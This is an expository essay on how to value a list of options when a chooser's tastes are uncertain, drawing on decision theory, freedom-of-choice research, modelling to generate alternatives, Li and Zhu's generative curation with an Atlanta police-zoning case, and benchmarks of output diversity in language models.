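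The cancellation is exact only if she trades savings for comfort one to one. If savings matter to her three times as much as comfort, with weights of 1.5 and 0.5, the first three plans are worth 2, 4 and 6 points, and she gains 2 by choosing. With the weights reversed, the first plan is best and she gains the same amount. An assistant that knew her weights could skip the list and book the best plan. The list is useful mainly because the assistant doesn't know them, so a good measure of the list has to account for that uncertainty.

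### The value of a set when tastes are uncertain

Suppose the assistant can describe several tastes $t$ that the chooser might have, with a probability $P(t)$ for each. If she will pick whichever option suits her best, the value of the set $S$ is

$$V(S) = \sum_t P(t)\,\max_{x \in S} u(x, t),$$

where $u(x, t)$ is the utility of option $x$ to someone with taste $t$. We find the best option for each possible taste, then average.

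Economists connect the idea with David Kreps, who in 1979 studied how people rank menus when they don't yet know what they will want from them. Economists call the resulting liking for larger menus a *preference for flexibility*. Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets*, apply the same formula to software that recommends products and call it the *expected utility of selection*. They contrast it with systems that define diversity by product attributes, without reference to beliefs about what the user values. Their software infers what it can about the user's preferences and leaves her to resolve the remaining uncertainty.

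Suppose the assistant believes there is a 60% chance that the traveller mainly wants to save money and a 40% chance that she mainly wants comfort. It has found four hotels, two of which differ only in colour.

| Hotel | Value if she wants to save | Value if she wants comfort | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic, white | 10 | 2 | 6.8 |
| Basic, green | 10 | 2 | 6.8 |
| Comfortable | 3 | 9 | 5.4 |
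| Mid-range | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |

The white hotel alone is worth 6.8. Adding the comfortable hotel raises the value of the set to $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 9 = 9.6$. Adding the green hotel leaves the value at 9.6, because it is no better than the white one for any taste. A measure based on photographs of the hotels might well have counted the green hotel as a distinct option.

The mid-range hotel adds nothing to that pair either. As a compromise, it has a higher expected value than the comfortable hotel and is the second-best single booking when her taste is unknown, but whichever taste she has, she will like one of the other two better. Viappiani and Boutilier call such an option *setwise dominated*.

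A program that lists the two hotels with the highest expected value would offer the white one and the green one, a pair worth only 6.8. Viappiani and Boutilier show that listing the top scorers would be the best policy if users picked from the list at random. The value of the set would then be the average of its members' expected values.

Selection gain is $V$ minus the average expected value of the options. For the white and comfortable hotels, it is $9.6 - 6.1 = 3.5$. If both hotels were 20 points worse under either taste, the gain would still be 3.5, but $V$ would fall to $-10.4$. The gain measures only how much choosing among the options helps, while $V$ also reflects how good they are, so a traveller who has to take one of the hotels should care about $V$.

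Extra options bring diminishing returns. A new option helps only if the chooser's tastes rank it above everything already on the list, and a longer list is harder to beat. Viappiani and Boutilier prove this and use it to justify starting with the best single option, then repeatedly adding whichever one raises the value of the set most. Here the program would start with one of the basic hotels. The comfortable hotel would then add 2.8, the mid-range one 1.6 and the other basic one nothing.

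These results change slightly if the traveller makes mistakes. Suppose she picks each hotel that isn't her favourite with probability 0.1. The white and comfortable hotels are then worth 8.90 as a pair, and adding the green hotel lowers the value to 8.62, because there are now two wrong hotels she could pick by accident when she wants comfort. So a duplicate that makes no difference to a perfect chooser can leave a fallible one worse off, even if its colour doesn't distract her.

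The assistant also learns which taste she has if she picks the comfortable hotel over the white one, whereas it would learn nothing from a choice between white and green. Viappiani and Boutilier proved that, if users always pick their favourite, the best list of a given length for serving the user now is also the best for learning what to offer next, though they had expected these aims to conflict. The result also holds, with a small adjustment about length, if users make mistakes at a constant rate, and it holds approximately if they make more mistakes when options are close in value.

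Viappiani and Boutilier also develop a cautious version for when the assistant has no reasonable way to put probabilities on her tastes. It minimises the most she could lose compared with the best hotel available. If the assistant can offer only one hotel, the mid-range one is safest, since it is never more than 4 points short of the best, while each of the others could be 7 short. If it can offer two, the safest pair leaves out the mid-range hotel, because a basic hotel and the comfortable one together leave no possible loss.

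All of this depends on the list of tastes. If the assistant hasn't considered that she might use a wheelchair, a step-free entrance adds nothing to $V$, however much it would matter to her. We could avoid listing tastes by averaging over every direction her preferences might take, as a measure called Gaussian width does, but we would still have to choose the axes for those directions.

### Attributes that count once

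Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe's approach, published in 2002, doesn't mention a chooser at all. As Bervoets and Gravel describe it, we list the attributes that matter, such as being a mammal, and give each attribute $a$ a weight $\lambda_a$. The diversity of a set is then the total weight of the attributes that at least one member has:

$$v(S) = \sum_{a \text{ present in } S} \lambda_a.$$

Each attribute counts once, however many options share it. Nehring and Puppe quote Thomas Aquinas, who held that an angel is worth more than a stone, but that two angels aren't therefore worth more than an angel and a stone. In a list of hotels, a second cheap hotel adds only the weight of the attributes the first one lacks. If its only new attribute is being green, and green has a weight of zero, it adds nothing.

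In some cases, $v(S)$ equals the value of the set, $V(S)$. Suppose each possible traveller needs one particular attribute and is satisfied by any hotel that has it. If we count a satisfied traveller as 1 and an unsatisfied one as 0, $V(S)$ is the probability that the set contains the attribute the traveller needs. This equals $v(S)$ when each attribute's weight is the probability that the traveller needs it.

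The two formulas also agree when value comes in degrees, provided we treat conditions such as "worth at least 6 to someone who wants to save" as attributes. For someone who wants to save, the four hotels are worth 3, 6 or 10 points. The steps up to those values are 3, 3 and 4 points, and each step's weight is its size times 0.6, the probability of that taste. For someone who wants comfort, the steps are 2, 4 and 3 points, each multiplied by 0.4. The white and comfortable hotels together reach every step, so the weights add up to $6 + 3.6 = 9.6$, as before. Attribute weights are therefore another way to express beliefs about what the chooser may want, and a planner who finds it easier to weigh attributes than to imagine tastes can start with the weights.

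Bervoets and Gravel object that such weights require more information than we have. Biologists would agree that a chimpanzee and a bee differ more than a trout and a salmon do, but few would say exactly twice as much. Bervoets and Gravel therefore look for a rule that needs only a ranking of pairs by dissimilarity. Their three axioms lead to a rule that compares sets by their two most dissimilar members and ignores the rest. If walking and taking the train are the most dissimilar ways to travel between two cities, the rule rates that pair as just as diverse as walking, cycling, driving and the train together. They themselves call this somewhat counterintuitive, and the rule gives no credit for adding cycling even when a commuter would prefer to cycle.

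Rough numbers seem better than none here. The assistant needs only a rough estimate of how likely someone is to want a second hotel after seeing the first, not an exact measure of how different the two are. An error in that estimate may put a slightly worse hotel on the list, but a rule based only on the extremes can leave out an entire group of travellers.

### Freedom apart from preference

In every version of $V$, an option that the chooser would never pick is worth nothing if she chooses perfectly. Many writers on freedom think this leaves something out. A citizen who would never emigrate or stand for office may still object to a ban on either.

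The simplest measure of freedom of choice counts the options. In 1990 Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu showed that a few plausible axioms imply that the set with more options offers more freedom. One axiom holds that all sets with a single option offer the same freedom, since none of them contains a choice. Someone forced to travel by blue car then has as much freedom as someone forced to take the train.

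Amartya Sen did much to establish that options can be valuable even when they don't lead to a better choice, but he objected to counting them without regard to preference. *Freedom counts* (Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the objection with two menus, one offering only a good apple and the other only a rotten one. A rule that only counts options ranks them equally. Sen holds that we can't measure freedom without knowing what people have reason to want, even though its value goes beyond its results.

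Puppe and Xu, in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, call an option *essential* to a set if removing it would reduce the person's freedom. They rank two sets by how many of the essential options in their union each contains. If every option is always essential, this is the counting rule. If only the person's favourite is essential, it is the standard economic rule that a set is as good as its best member. Between these extremes, we can treat an option as essential if it is best under at least one preference that a reasonable person might hold. The white hotel and the comfortable hotel would then be essential, but the mid-range one wouldn't.

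This compromise has a serious flaw: its ranking can be circular. Suppose we compare three sets of options for a visitor: three modest boat trips, two museums, and one excellent boat trip that any reasonable person would prefer to the modest ones. The modest trips beat the museums by three essential options to two, and the museums beat the excellent trip by two to one. But the excellent trip beats the modest ones by one to zero, since none of them is essential beside it. $V$ can't produce a cycle because it gives every set a single number. It also reflects how much better the excellent trip is, which the count of essential options leaves out.

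Counting also treats a red bus and a blue bus as two options. Pattanaik and Xu addressed this in *On diversity and freedom of choice* (2000). According to Bervoets and Gravel, the rule in that paper treats any two options as either similar or dissimilar, sorts the set into the smallest possible number of groups of similar options, and counts the groups. The two buses count as one option, and adding a car makes two. But the rule ignores degrees of similarity, so a bicycle and a moped must count either as the same option or as being as different as a bicycle and an aeroplane.

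In *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, van Hees (2004) looked for a ranking of freedom that would respond to the diversity of options without using anyone's preferences. He examined several ways of measuring the distance between an option and a set, and each led to an impossibility result, meaning no ranking could satisfy all his conditions.

This result concerns freedom and doesn't limit what we can say about a chooser's power over the outcome. Van Hees excluded preferences from the start, whereas $V$ consists almost entirely of them. The dispute over whether two one-option menus are equally free also concerns freedom. Neither menu leaves anything to select, although the good apple is better to have. Whether unused options have value is another question about freedom. People who disagree about it can still agree that a third hotel identical to the first gives the traveller no more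 influence over her holiday.

More of the disputes about selective power are open to evidence, such as which tastes the chooser may have, how probable each is, how often she picks the wrong option and how strongly her valuations of two options are correlated. Sugden's approach to freedom falls somewhere in between. He would judge a set of options by the range of preferences a person might reasonably have had, which could include some that an assistant is certain this traveller lacks. On that view, the list should serve those preferences as well as her actual ones.

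### Do people value options they won't use?

Ferreira and colleagues surveyed 4,902 people in ten countries about two patients, Mr Green and Mr Yellow, who were identical except that their insurance plans covered different hospitals. Each hospital had a percentage score for its staff and another for its comfort. For each of 15 pairs of plans, respondents said which patient had more freedom of choice, which hospital was best and which plan was better overall.

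Most people judged freedom largely by counting options. The researchers matched each person's answers to the closest of 23 theoretical rules, and 68% fitted a rule that put the size of the set first. Only 3% fitted a rule based on the range of preferences someone might reasonably hold, although philosophers and economists often favour such rules. Similarity made little difference, as 73% said the larger plan offered more freedom when it added a hospital much like the two already in it, and 75% said so when the added hospital was clearly different. However, the hospitals in the two questions also varied in quality.

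Judgements of the whole plan were more mixed. In one question, both patients could use two good hospitals, and one could also use a third that scored 20% for staff and 30% for comfort. About 55% said the third hospital gave him more freedom, but only 25% said it made his plan better, and 28% said it made the plan worse. In another question, 69% saw more freedom in a plan with three mediocre hospitals than in a plan with one very good hospital, but 73% thought the one-hospital plan was better overall.

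Ferreira and colleagues looked at cases where a respondent thought one plan offered more freedom but no better top hospital. In 48% of these cases, the respondent still rated the freer plan better overall, which the researchers take as evidence that people value freedom for its own sake. The figure was 56% when the best hospitals were equally good and 27% when the freer plan's best hospital was worse. A wish to keep options open can't easily explain these answers, since many of the extra hospitals were worse in both respects than one already available.

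The survey is a limited guide to how people choose for themselves. Respondents gave up nothing for the larger plan, and they always answered the question about freedom before judging the plan overall, which may have prompted them to think about freedom. Ferreira and colleagues acknowledge that a 2020 laboratory experiment by Le Lec and Tarroux found nearly the opposite, with people valuing a menu less than their favourite item on it. They suggest that the participants feared making a mistake. Other experiments they cite found that people will pay to keep control of a decision. Those experiments may be the better comparison for someone using an AI assistant, though they concern who decides rather than how many options there are.

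The survey is stronger evidence about how people perceive freedom, because the pattern was similar in all ten countries and held after the researchers removed inattentive respondents. If travellers judge their freedom in the same way, an assistant could make them feel freer without giving them more power over where they stay, by adding hotels that none of them would book or a near-copy of one already listed.

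## How should options vary when some of the chooser's criteria are unknown?

An assistant that judges options against a list of possible tastes can't recognize when an option suits a taste missing from the list. Engineers planning sewers and land use faced this problem in the 1970s. They concluded that a computer should produce several plans that differ greatly in what would be built, as long as each scores nearly as well as the best one.

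### Plans that score nearly as well

Brill (1979), in *The Use of Optimization Models in Public-Sector Planning*, objected to using computer models to find "the answer". Some models found the cheapest plan. Others had several objectives and eliminated any plan that was inferior to another on all of them. Brill pointed out that both kinds of model leave out things that matter, so the best plan may be among the eliminated plans.

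Suppose the traveller's assistant scores hotels on price and comfort. The Grand costs £1,100 and rates 8 out of 10 for comfort, while the Mill costs £1,180 and rates 7. The assistant drops the Mill because it is worse on both. But the Mill is five minutes from a hospital and the Grand is an hour away, which may matter more to her than a difference of £80 and one point of comfort.

Brill, Chang and Hopkins (1982) observed in *Modeling to Generate Alternatives* that a complex planning problem often has many solutions that score almost the same on the modelled issues but differ drastically in what gets built. Some may be much better than others on the issues the model omits. The computer should therefore generate a few plans that all score well but differ greatly, and people should do the rest of the planning. This approach is called *modelling to generate alternatives*, or MGA.

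The best argument for varying options along dimensions nobody has named is that the planner can cap the cost of variety without capping its benefit. If the planner rejects any plan that costs over 10% more than the cheapest, for instance, there is still no cap on how much better one of the remaining plans may turn out to be on an omitted issue. Other plans will be worse on that issue, but they do little harm if the chooser can recognise and reject them.

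The argument holds only if the chooser can notice the difference. The police can see from a map that a boundary cuts across a highway, but the traveller can't see from a hotel listing that the bathroom door is too narrow for her wheelchair. A list of hotels with different door widths therefore gives her no more control over the width than a single hotel would.

*Methods for Generating Alternative Solutions to Water Resources Planning Problems* (Chang, Brill and Hopkins, 1981) describes a procedure called Hop, Skip and Jump. The planner first finds the cheapest plan and sets a cost ceiling somewhat above it. The computer then looks for the plan under the ceiling that makes the least use of the cheapest plan's facilities. Each further search avoids the facilities in all the earlier plans, and the process stops when every possible facility has appeared at least once.

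They tried it on a regional wastewater system with 15 sources of waste, 12 possible sites for treatment plants and 15 possible pipeline links. The cheapest system had six plants and nine pipelines and cost $1.917 million a year. When the cost was allowed to be up to 10% higher, the next solution had nine plants, replaced all nine pipelines with seven different ones, and cost $2.076 million. The last had eleven plants and four pipelines and cost $2.108 million. A town that didn't want one large treatment works nearby would have had alternatives, even though the model didn't include towns or their objections.

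If such an objection comes up and planners can quantify it, Chang and colleagues suggest adding it to the model and generating a new set of plans. The alternatives thus help people find out what the model lacks, much as the traveller realised she cared about hospitals when she read plan five.

Brill, Flach and colleagues (1990), in *MGA*, presented some experimental evidence that people working with a computer make better decisions when they see a few different alternatives than when they see a homogeneous set.

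"Different" still needs a definition, and Chang and colleagues acknowledged that they had little basis for choosing one. One of their measures counted the facilities that appeared in one plan but not the other, so two plans with the same plants were identical even if a plant had a capacity of 5 in one and 1,000 in the other. Another measure added up the differences in capacity, a choice they described as arbitrary. Neither measure distinguished moving a plant to the next village from moving it across the county. They concluded that each analyst or decision-maker may want their own measure.

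So MGA doesn't escape the choice of axes. The procedure varies the quantities that the model already contains, and it helps with omitted issues only if those issues depend on the same quantities. Bergup, Finke and colleagues (2026), in *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives*, make this criticism of energy planning, where MGA is now common. Modellers decide along which dimensions the plans will differ, so any match with what stakeholders care about may be incidental. (Their own method, discussed later, starts from objectives that stakeholders name.)

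### A modelled part and a hidden part

Li and Zhu try to derive the right kind of difference from the chooser's interests. They call their approach *generative curation*, and it starts by splitting the value of an option $a$ to the chooser into two parts:

$$\ell(a) = Y(a) + U(a).$$

$Y(a)$ is the best prediction of the option's value from everything the planner can observe, and $U(a)$ is the rest of that value. Earlier formulas used $U$ for total utility, but here it covers only the hidden part. In Li and Zhu's house-search example, $Y$ reflects price, floor area and commuting time, while $U$ might include the character of the neighbourhood.

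Since $Y$ uses all the planner's information, $U$ averages zero among options that look alike to the planner, so the planner can't tell which of them have a high $U$. But the planner can offer several options whose $U$ may differ and let the chooser find the best.

Suppose the generator draws $k$ options $A_1, \dots, A_k$ independently from the same source, and the chooser takes the one with the highest total value. Li and Zhu prove that

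$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i \ell(A_i)\big] = \mathbb{E}[Y(A)] + \mathbb{E}\big[\max_i U(A_i)\big] + R, \qquad |R| \le 2\delta.$$

The expected value of the chooser's pick is the average modelled value plus a *curation gain*, up to an error $R$. The curation gain is the expected maximum hidden value among the options. The error arises because the options also differ slightly in modelled value. To bound $R$, we choose a reference level and let $\delta$ be at least the expected gap between that level and the modelled value furthest from it.

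To prove this, we first replace every modelled value with the reference level. No option's total changes by more than the largest gap, so neither does the maximum, and the average change is at most $\delta$. We then replace the reference level with the average modelled value, which changes the maximum by at most another $\delta$.

For example, if every plan has a modelled value between 98 and 102, we can take 100 as the reference level and 2 as $\delta$, so the error is at most 4. That is tolerable if the curation gain is around 14, but it could exceed a gain of 3. The formula is therefore most useful when the listed plans score almost equally and the omitted issues are important. Brill recommended generating alternatives under the same conditions.

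### When two options are redundant

To calculate the curation gain, we need to know how the options' hidden values are related. Li and Zhu assume that $U$ is a *Gaussian process*, a random function whose values at any set of options follow a joint normal distribution. Each possible function describes one way the chooser might feel about all the options, so the assistant considers infinitely many possible tastes instead of the previous section's short list, without having to specify each one.

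Two things describe the process, apart from its average of zero. One is $\sigma$, the standard deviation of hidden value, which measures how much the omitted issues matter. The other is the kernel $\kappa(a, a')$, which gives the correlation between the hidden values of two options. The curation gain is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i U(A_i)\big] = \sigma\,\mathbb{E}\big[w(A_1, \dots, A_k)\big],$$

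where the *Gaussian width* $w$ is the expected maximum of $k$ normal variables with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and the correlations given by the kernel. It extends the earlier formula for selection gain, which gave every pair the same correlation, to lists in which some pairs are more alike than others.

Two options are redundant when the chooser's hidden valuations of them move together, even if the options look very different. A lake hotel and a harbour hotel may be redundant to someone who cares about the quality of the food but hasn't said so, if both belong to a chain with one central kitchen. Two options whose hidden valuations have a correlation of 0.9 have less than a third of the width of two uncorrelated ones, and the width is zero if the valuations always agree.

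Li and Zhu also prove that if every pair of options in one list is at least as far apart as the corresponding pair in another, the first list has at least as much width. This supports spreading options out, but distance here means the typical size of the gap between two options' hidden values. Distance on a map or between two descriptions matters only if it predicts that gap.

Longer lists bring diminishing returns here too. The gain from $k$ options can't exceed $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln k}$, which is $2.04\sigma$ for eight options and $3.03\sigma$ for a hundred. A larger $\sigma$ makes the planner willing to accept a lower average modelled value in return for more width. In one illustration, Li and Zhu drew 20 options at random from all those whose modelled value was within a set margin of the best. The best margin was about 0.16, because narrower margins left the chooser little to choose between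 and wider ones let in too many poor options.

### Balanced, extreme or spread out

The makeup of a good list depends on the kernel. To isolate the kernel's effect, Li and Zhu ignore modelled value and ask which way of drawing options gives the greatest expected width. They find three patterns.

The simplest case is a set of categories that the planner has no reason to rank. Suppose a traveller might go to a lake, a city or the mountains. She values all holidays of one type equally, but the planner doesn't know how much, and her values for any two types are equally correlated. The generator should then draw each type a third of the time, regardless of how many holidays of that type are available. Even in a country with 500 lakes and three cities, a third of the draws should be lakes and a third should be cities.

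However, independent draws waste places on this list by repeating categories. Three draws from three categories include all three only 22% of the time. If the categories are uncorrelated, the expected width is 0.56, the same as for a list with only two different categories, while taking one option from each gives 0.85. Li and Zhu restrict their theory to independent draws to keep it tractable, and large numbers of options are easy to generate that way. For a short list, choosing the options together is clearly better.

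When the unknown part of an option's value steadily rises or falls along one dimension, the list should include options from both ends. Suppose hotels range from silent to very lively, and the traveller either likes or dislikes liveliness, to a degree the assistant doesn't know. If she likes it, the liveliest hotel is best, and if she dislikes it, the quietest is. Hotels in between are never her favourite, so the assistant should draw each end half the time. Adding hotels in between doesn't improve a list that already has both ends.

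Li and Zhu show that the same advice holds approximately for any kernel under which neighbouring options have almost the same hidden value, provided the correlation stays high across the whole range. If the correlation drops within the range, options in the middle can be worth including again. When they solved the problem numerically with a smooth kernel and several rates of decline, the best distribution tended to concentrate at both ends and in the centre.

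Options should fill the whole range when even small differences can matter. On a seafront, for example, one hotel may face a noisy bar while the next looks onto a park, so knowing how a traveller would feel about the hotels at either end leaves much uncertain about those in between. For lists of two, Li and Zhu derive a distribution that covers the whole seafront but favours its ends. With the kernel they use as their main example, 62% of draws fall in the first or last tenth of the seafront, compared with 20% if the generator drew evenly.

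The extreme list and the spread-out list both assume that the traveller's opinion of one hotel is a good guide to her opinion of its neighbour. The extreme list assumes that this correlation falls with the square of the distance between hotels, and so hardly at all for close neighbours, while the spread-out list assumes that it falls in proportion to the distance. Few planners could tell which is true of a person they have just met, yet the choice determines whether the list includes any hotels in the middle.

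### Learning from comparisons

Watching the chooser compare options can reduce this uncertainty. If she prefers $a_1$ to $a_2$, then $\ell(a_1) > \ell(a_2)$, which means that

$$U(a_1) - U(a_2) > Y(a_2) - Y(a_1).$$

The planner knows the right-hand side, so her preference sets a lower limit on the difference in hidden value. This also changes what the planner should expect of options she hasn't seen. Let $D$ be the difference $U(a_1) - U(a_2)$, with standard deviation $\sigma_D$, and let $c$ be the covariance between $D$ and the hidden value of some other option. Li and Zhu show that the expected hidden value of that option changes by

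$$\frac{c}{\sigma_D}\,\lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is how many standard deviations above its mean we should expect $D$ to be, now that we know it exceeded the limit.

Suppose the assistant offers a harbour hotel and a hill hotel with equal modelled values and uncorrelated hidden values, each with a standard deviation of 1. The traveller prefers the harbour hotel. A second harbour hotel's hidden value has a correlation of 0.8 with the first's and 0.1 with the hill hotel's, so $c$ is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. Her choice raises the second harbour hotel's expected hidden value from 0 to 0.39. If she had chosen the first harbour hotel even though its modelled value was 1 point lower, the rise would have been 0.64, because she would have given up modelled value for it. The expected hidden value of an option equally correlated with both original hotels would not have changed.

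The formula is exact for the first comparison. After that, the distribution is no longer normal, but Li and Zhu's faster method treats it as normal, so later updates are approximate.

A larger worry is that the kernel determines which other options the assistant rates higher after each choice. The traveller may have picked the harbour hotel because it had a ramp. An assistant whose kernel groups hotels by setting will then rate every harbour hotel higher, including those with stairs, and leave its rating of a hill hotel with a ramp unchanged. More comparisons might correct this, but only if they include hotels whose access varies independently of their setting, and the kernel gives the assistant no reason to offer those.

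### Tests with simulated choosers

Li and Zhu implement the theory in two ways. One trains a neural network to turn random numbers into options, rewarding it for batches with a high average modelled value and a large width. The other is a sequential search that keeps a store of recent options and repeatedly looks for a new one that has a good modelled value and adds width to samples from the store. The search suits problems such as timetables and maps, where options don't vary continuously.

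They compared these methods with four others on three artificial problems. In the first, the options were points on a line, and their modelled value followed a bell-shaped curve. In the second, the options were points on a square, and their modelled value formed a bumpy surface. The third was the knapsack problem, in which the chooser selects from ten items without exceeding a weight limit. In each of 50 trials, they drew a new hidden function, let every method propose 20 options and gave the chooser the best of each method's 20. The table shows each method's average *regret*, which is how far its best proposal fell short of the best possible option.

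| Method | Line | Square | Knapsack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neural generator (curation) | 0.005 | 0.573 | not applicable |
| Sequential search (curation) | 0.002 | 0.695 | 0.049 |
| Search for options far apart | 0.110 | 1.41 | 0.424 |
| Modelled value plus random noise | 0.159 | 1.44 | 0.440 |
| Modelled value only | 0.261 | 1.70 | 0.696 |
| Random options | 0.215 | 2.21 | 1.31 |

The comparison with the search for distant options is the most informative, since that method also aims for variety. Li and Zhu measured how weakly the hidden values of each method's options were correlated, with 1 meaning no correlation. On the line, the distance search scored 0.771 and the neural generator 0.773, but the generator's regret was less than a twentieth as large. On the square, the distance search produced the more varied list, scoring 0.901 against 0.875, but had more than twice the generator's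 regret. It gave up too much modelled value to get that variety, or gave up value in the wrong places.

These conditions favour curation, however, because Li and Zhu drew the hidden values from a Gaussian process, which is what their methods assume. The methods also need a kernel and a value of $\sigma$. Li and Zhu tried different values of $\sigma$ but report no test with the wrong kernel. The results therefore show that the calculation works for a chooser who fits its assumptions, but they do not show how many people do.

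### The Atlanta police map

The paper's real-world planning problem is dividing Atlanta into police patrol zones. After the city last redrew its zones in 2011, its population grew and response times to urgent calls lengthened. The task was to assign 78 small areas to six zones so that the workload, estimated from emergency calls between 2013 and 2017, varied as little as possible between zones. Each zone had to be in one piece, and a new map could move at most nine areas to a different zone.

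An optimisation model produced the map with the most even workload, but the police department rejected it because the boundaries didn't account for traffic constraints and cut off access to some highways. Brill described this sort of failure, and it happened here even though the model had a well-defined objective and a correct solution.

Li and Zhu used their sequential search to generate alternatives. The old map had a workload variance of 16.77, and four maps chosen at random from the search's output ranged from 7.99 to 8.73. One of the four closely resembled the map the department adopted in 2019. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the adopted map was also meant to even out the workload without changing too much, and any good map under the same constraints would probably look something like it. Also, no one asked police officers to choose from the generated set.

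Li and Zhu had no data on what the department thought of the maps, so they simulated its hidden preferences with another Gaussian process. When they offered five maps, their search had the lowest regret with $\sigma$ set between 10 and 1,000. They give the true value in the simulation as 10 in one place and 100 in another. They describe the case as an illustration, not a field test of human preferences.

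The choice of $\sigma$, which an analyst had to guess, visibly affected the maps. When Li and Zhu set it to 1, all five maps were identical, so a police chief would have had no choice. At 10, the chief would have had a good choice, because the maps differed considerably and the workload was only slightly less even. At 50, the maps differed more, but the workload was noticeably less balanced.

In this simulation, Li and Zhu measured the distance between two maps by recording whether each of the 78 areas belongs to each of the six zones and counting the entries that differ. Moving one area to another zone changes two entries. For the knapsack problem, their kernel set the correlation at distance $d$ to $e^{-d/0.5}$. They seem to have used the same kernel for Atlanta, in which case moving a single area reduces the correlation to $e^{-4}$, or about 0.02.

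With this kernel, almost any two distinct maps count as unrelated, so the simulated police department might rate one map highly and another very poorly even if they differed in a single area. A real department could react that way if the area contained a highway junction, but most such changes would surely leave its opinion about the same. The search therefore had little need to find out which differences matter. It only had to find good maps that weren't identical, which is much easier.

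### Where the assumptions can fail

The theory depends on the chooser always picking the best option on the list. Suppose $\sigma$ is 1 and an assistant can offer either five copies of its top-scoring plan or five varied plans that each score 1 point lower, with uncorrelated hidden values. A traveller who always recognises the best plan gains 1.16 points on average from the variety, which leaves her 0.16 ahead after the 1-point loss in score. If her judgement has a correlation of 0.8 with the true hidden value, her gain falls to 0.93 and she would do better with the copies. So even a fairly good judge can lose from variety when the formula predicts a gain. Including the top-scoring plan in the varied list would reduce this risk, though she might still pass over it for something worse.

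Li and Zhu acknowledge other limits. They assume that the chooser takes one of the listed options whole, whereas a real planner might adopt half of one and change the rest. A normal distribution also leaves little room for extreme reactions, such as a traveller's reaction to a hotel they can't enter. Finally, a chooser may be consistently biased for or against a whole region of options without the planner knowing about the bias.

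That kind of bias would undermine the split between $Y$ and $U$. Hidden value averages zero only if $Y$ is an unbiased prediction of what the chooser wants, and a planner's objective usually isn't one. The model in Atlanta could measure evenness of workload. If the most even maps also tend to cut across highways, hidden value will be lowest where modelled value is highest, and a search limited to maps near the top score will stay among those the police dislike.

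A wrong kernel can understate or overstate the correlation between options. If the assistant treats eight hotels with similar entrances as uncorrelated, a traveller whose hidden concern is access will gain much less than the assistant predicts, because the hotels differ in ways that don't help her. The list will still score well on the assistant's own measure. The assistant may also have left out a hotel with a ramp because it was next door to one already listed and looked redundant.

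Whether an extreme list is best can depend on the assumed form of the preference. Suppose hotels range from 0 (silent) to 1 (very lively) and the assistant can offer two. If the traveller wants either as much liveliness as possible or as little, a pair at 0 and 1 gives her twice the gain of a pair at 0.25 and 0.75. But if she prefers a particular level, equally likely to be anywhere on the scale, the moderate pair is better. Its closer hotel is on average 0.125 from her ideal, compared with 0.25 for the extreme pair.

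An assistant that doesn't know which kind of preference the traveller has could compromise and offer hotels at 0.125 and 0.875 on the liveliness scale. She would then get 75% of the greatest possible gain if she wants either as much liveliness as possible or as little, and would be 0.16 from her ideal on average if she prefers a particular level. This is much better than committing to the wrong kind of preference. But the compromise works because both kinds concern liveliness. Moving the two hotels along that scale doesn't help a traveller whose unspoken concern is the distance to a hospital.

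## Does variety in AI output amount to useful variety?

Li and Zhu tested their methods on simulated choosers, but studies of real language models usually have no chooser. Researchers send a model the same request many times and count the different answers, so the result depends on which answers they treat as the same.

### When two answers count as the same

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) treats two outputs as different only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Outputs that fail this test, such as two stories with the same plot but different character names, are *functionally equivalent*.

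Zhang and colleagues labelled 1,100 pairs of outputs by this standard and used 1,000 of them to train a small language model to make the same judgement. On the other 100 pairs, the model agreed with the human labels 79% of the time according to the main text and 71% according to an appendix. To count distinct answers, their program compares each new answer with one member of each existing group in turn. The answer joins the first group that matches, or starts a new group if none does.

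This sorting assumes that if one output adds nothing for a user who has seen another, the reverse is also true, which isn't always the case. Someone who has read a detailed itinerary gains nothing from a one-line summary of it, but someone who read the summary first would gain from the itinerary.

Zhang and colleagues tested 20 models on a benchmark of 1,100 prompts that have many good answers, collecting ten answers to each prompt from each model. GPT-4o averaged 2.88 distinct answers out of ten and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.76, while Llama-3.2-1B, a far smaller model, averaged 6.74. These models are now old, but researchers still use the benchmark.

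A second score takes quality into account. It assumes that after each answer the user asks for another with probability $p$, set at 0.8, and that a repeated answer is worth nothing:

$$\text{score} = \frac{n_1 q_1 + p\,n_2 q_2 + \dots + p^{k-1} n_k q_k}{1 + p + \dots + p^{k-1}}.$$

Here $q_i$ is the quality of answer $i$ on a scale from 1 to 10, and $n_i$ is 1 if the answer is new and 0 if it repeats an earlier one. Ten answers of quality 8 score 8 if they are all distinct and 1.8 if they are all equivalent. Llama-3.2-1B scored 2.81, below GPT-4o's 3.27, because many of its distinct answers were poor.

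Programs allow a stricter test because researchers can run them. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) wrote 108 programming tasks that specified the input but left open what to do with it. They had each model write 32 programs per task. They counted a program as valid if it ran without errors and returned something for every test input, and counted two valid programs as the same if their outputs were identical on all the test inputs.

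One study compared base models, which have only learned to continue text, with models tuned further on preferences between answers. The preference-tuned models produced less varied programs, as measured by embeddings of the code, but more distinct valid programs, because many more of their programs worked. Their valid programs were still more repetitive than those of models tuned only on example answers. Preference tuning would therefore seem to reduce variety if one compared only the text, even though it provides more options to someone who needs a batch of different working programs.

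The pairwise version of the score for code counts a working program and a broken one as different. If 16 of the 32 programs were working and identical and the other 16 were broken, the score would be 0.52 out of 1. Some of the preference-tuned models' measured advantage may come from such pairs. These models also did better in creative writing, where the formula doesn't have this flaw, although another language model judged both quality and similarity in that test.

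Program behaviour is an objective standard, but it isn't always what a user cares about. A program that returns a sum and one that returns the sum plus one count as different. Two programs with the same output count as one, even if one takes a second to run and the other takes an hour.

### Definitions that change with the task

A standard for useful variety that suits one kind of request may not suit another. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) describes training a separate classifier for mathematics, because NoveltyBench's classifier covers only tasks without checkable answers.

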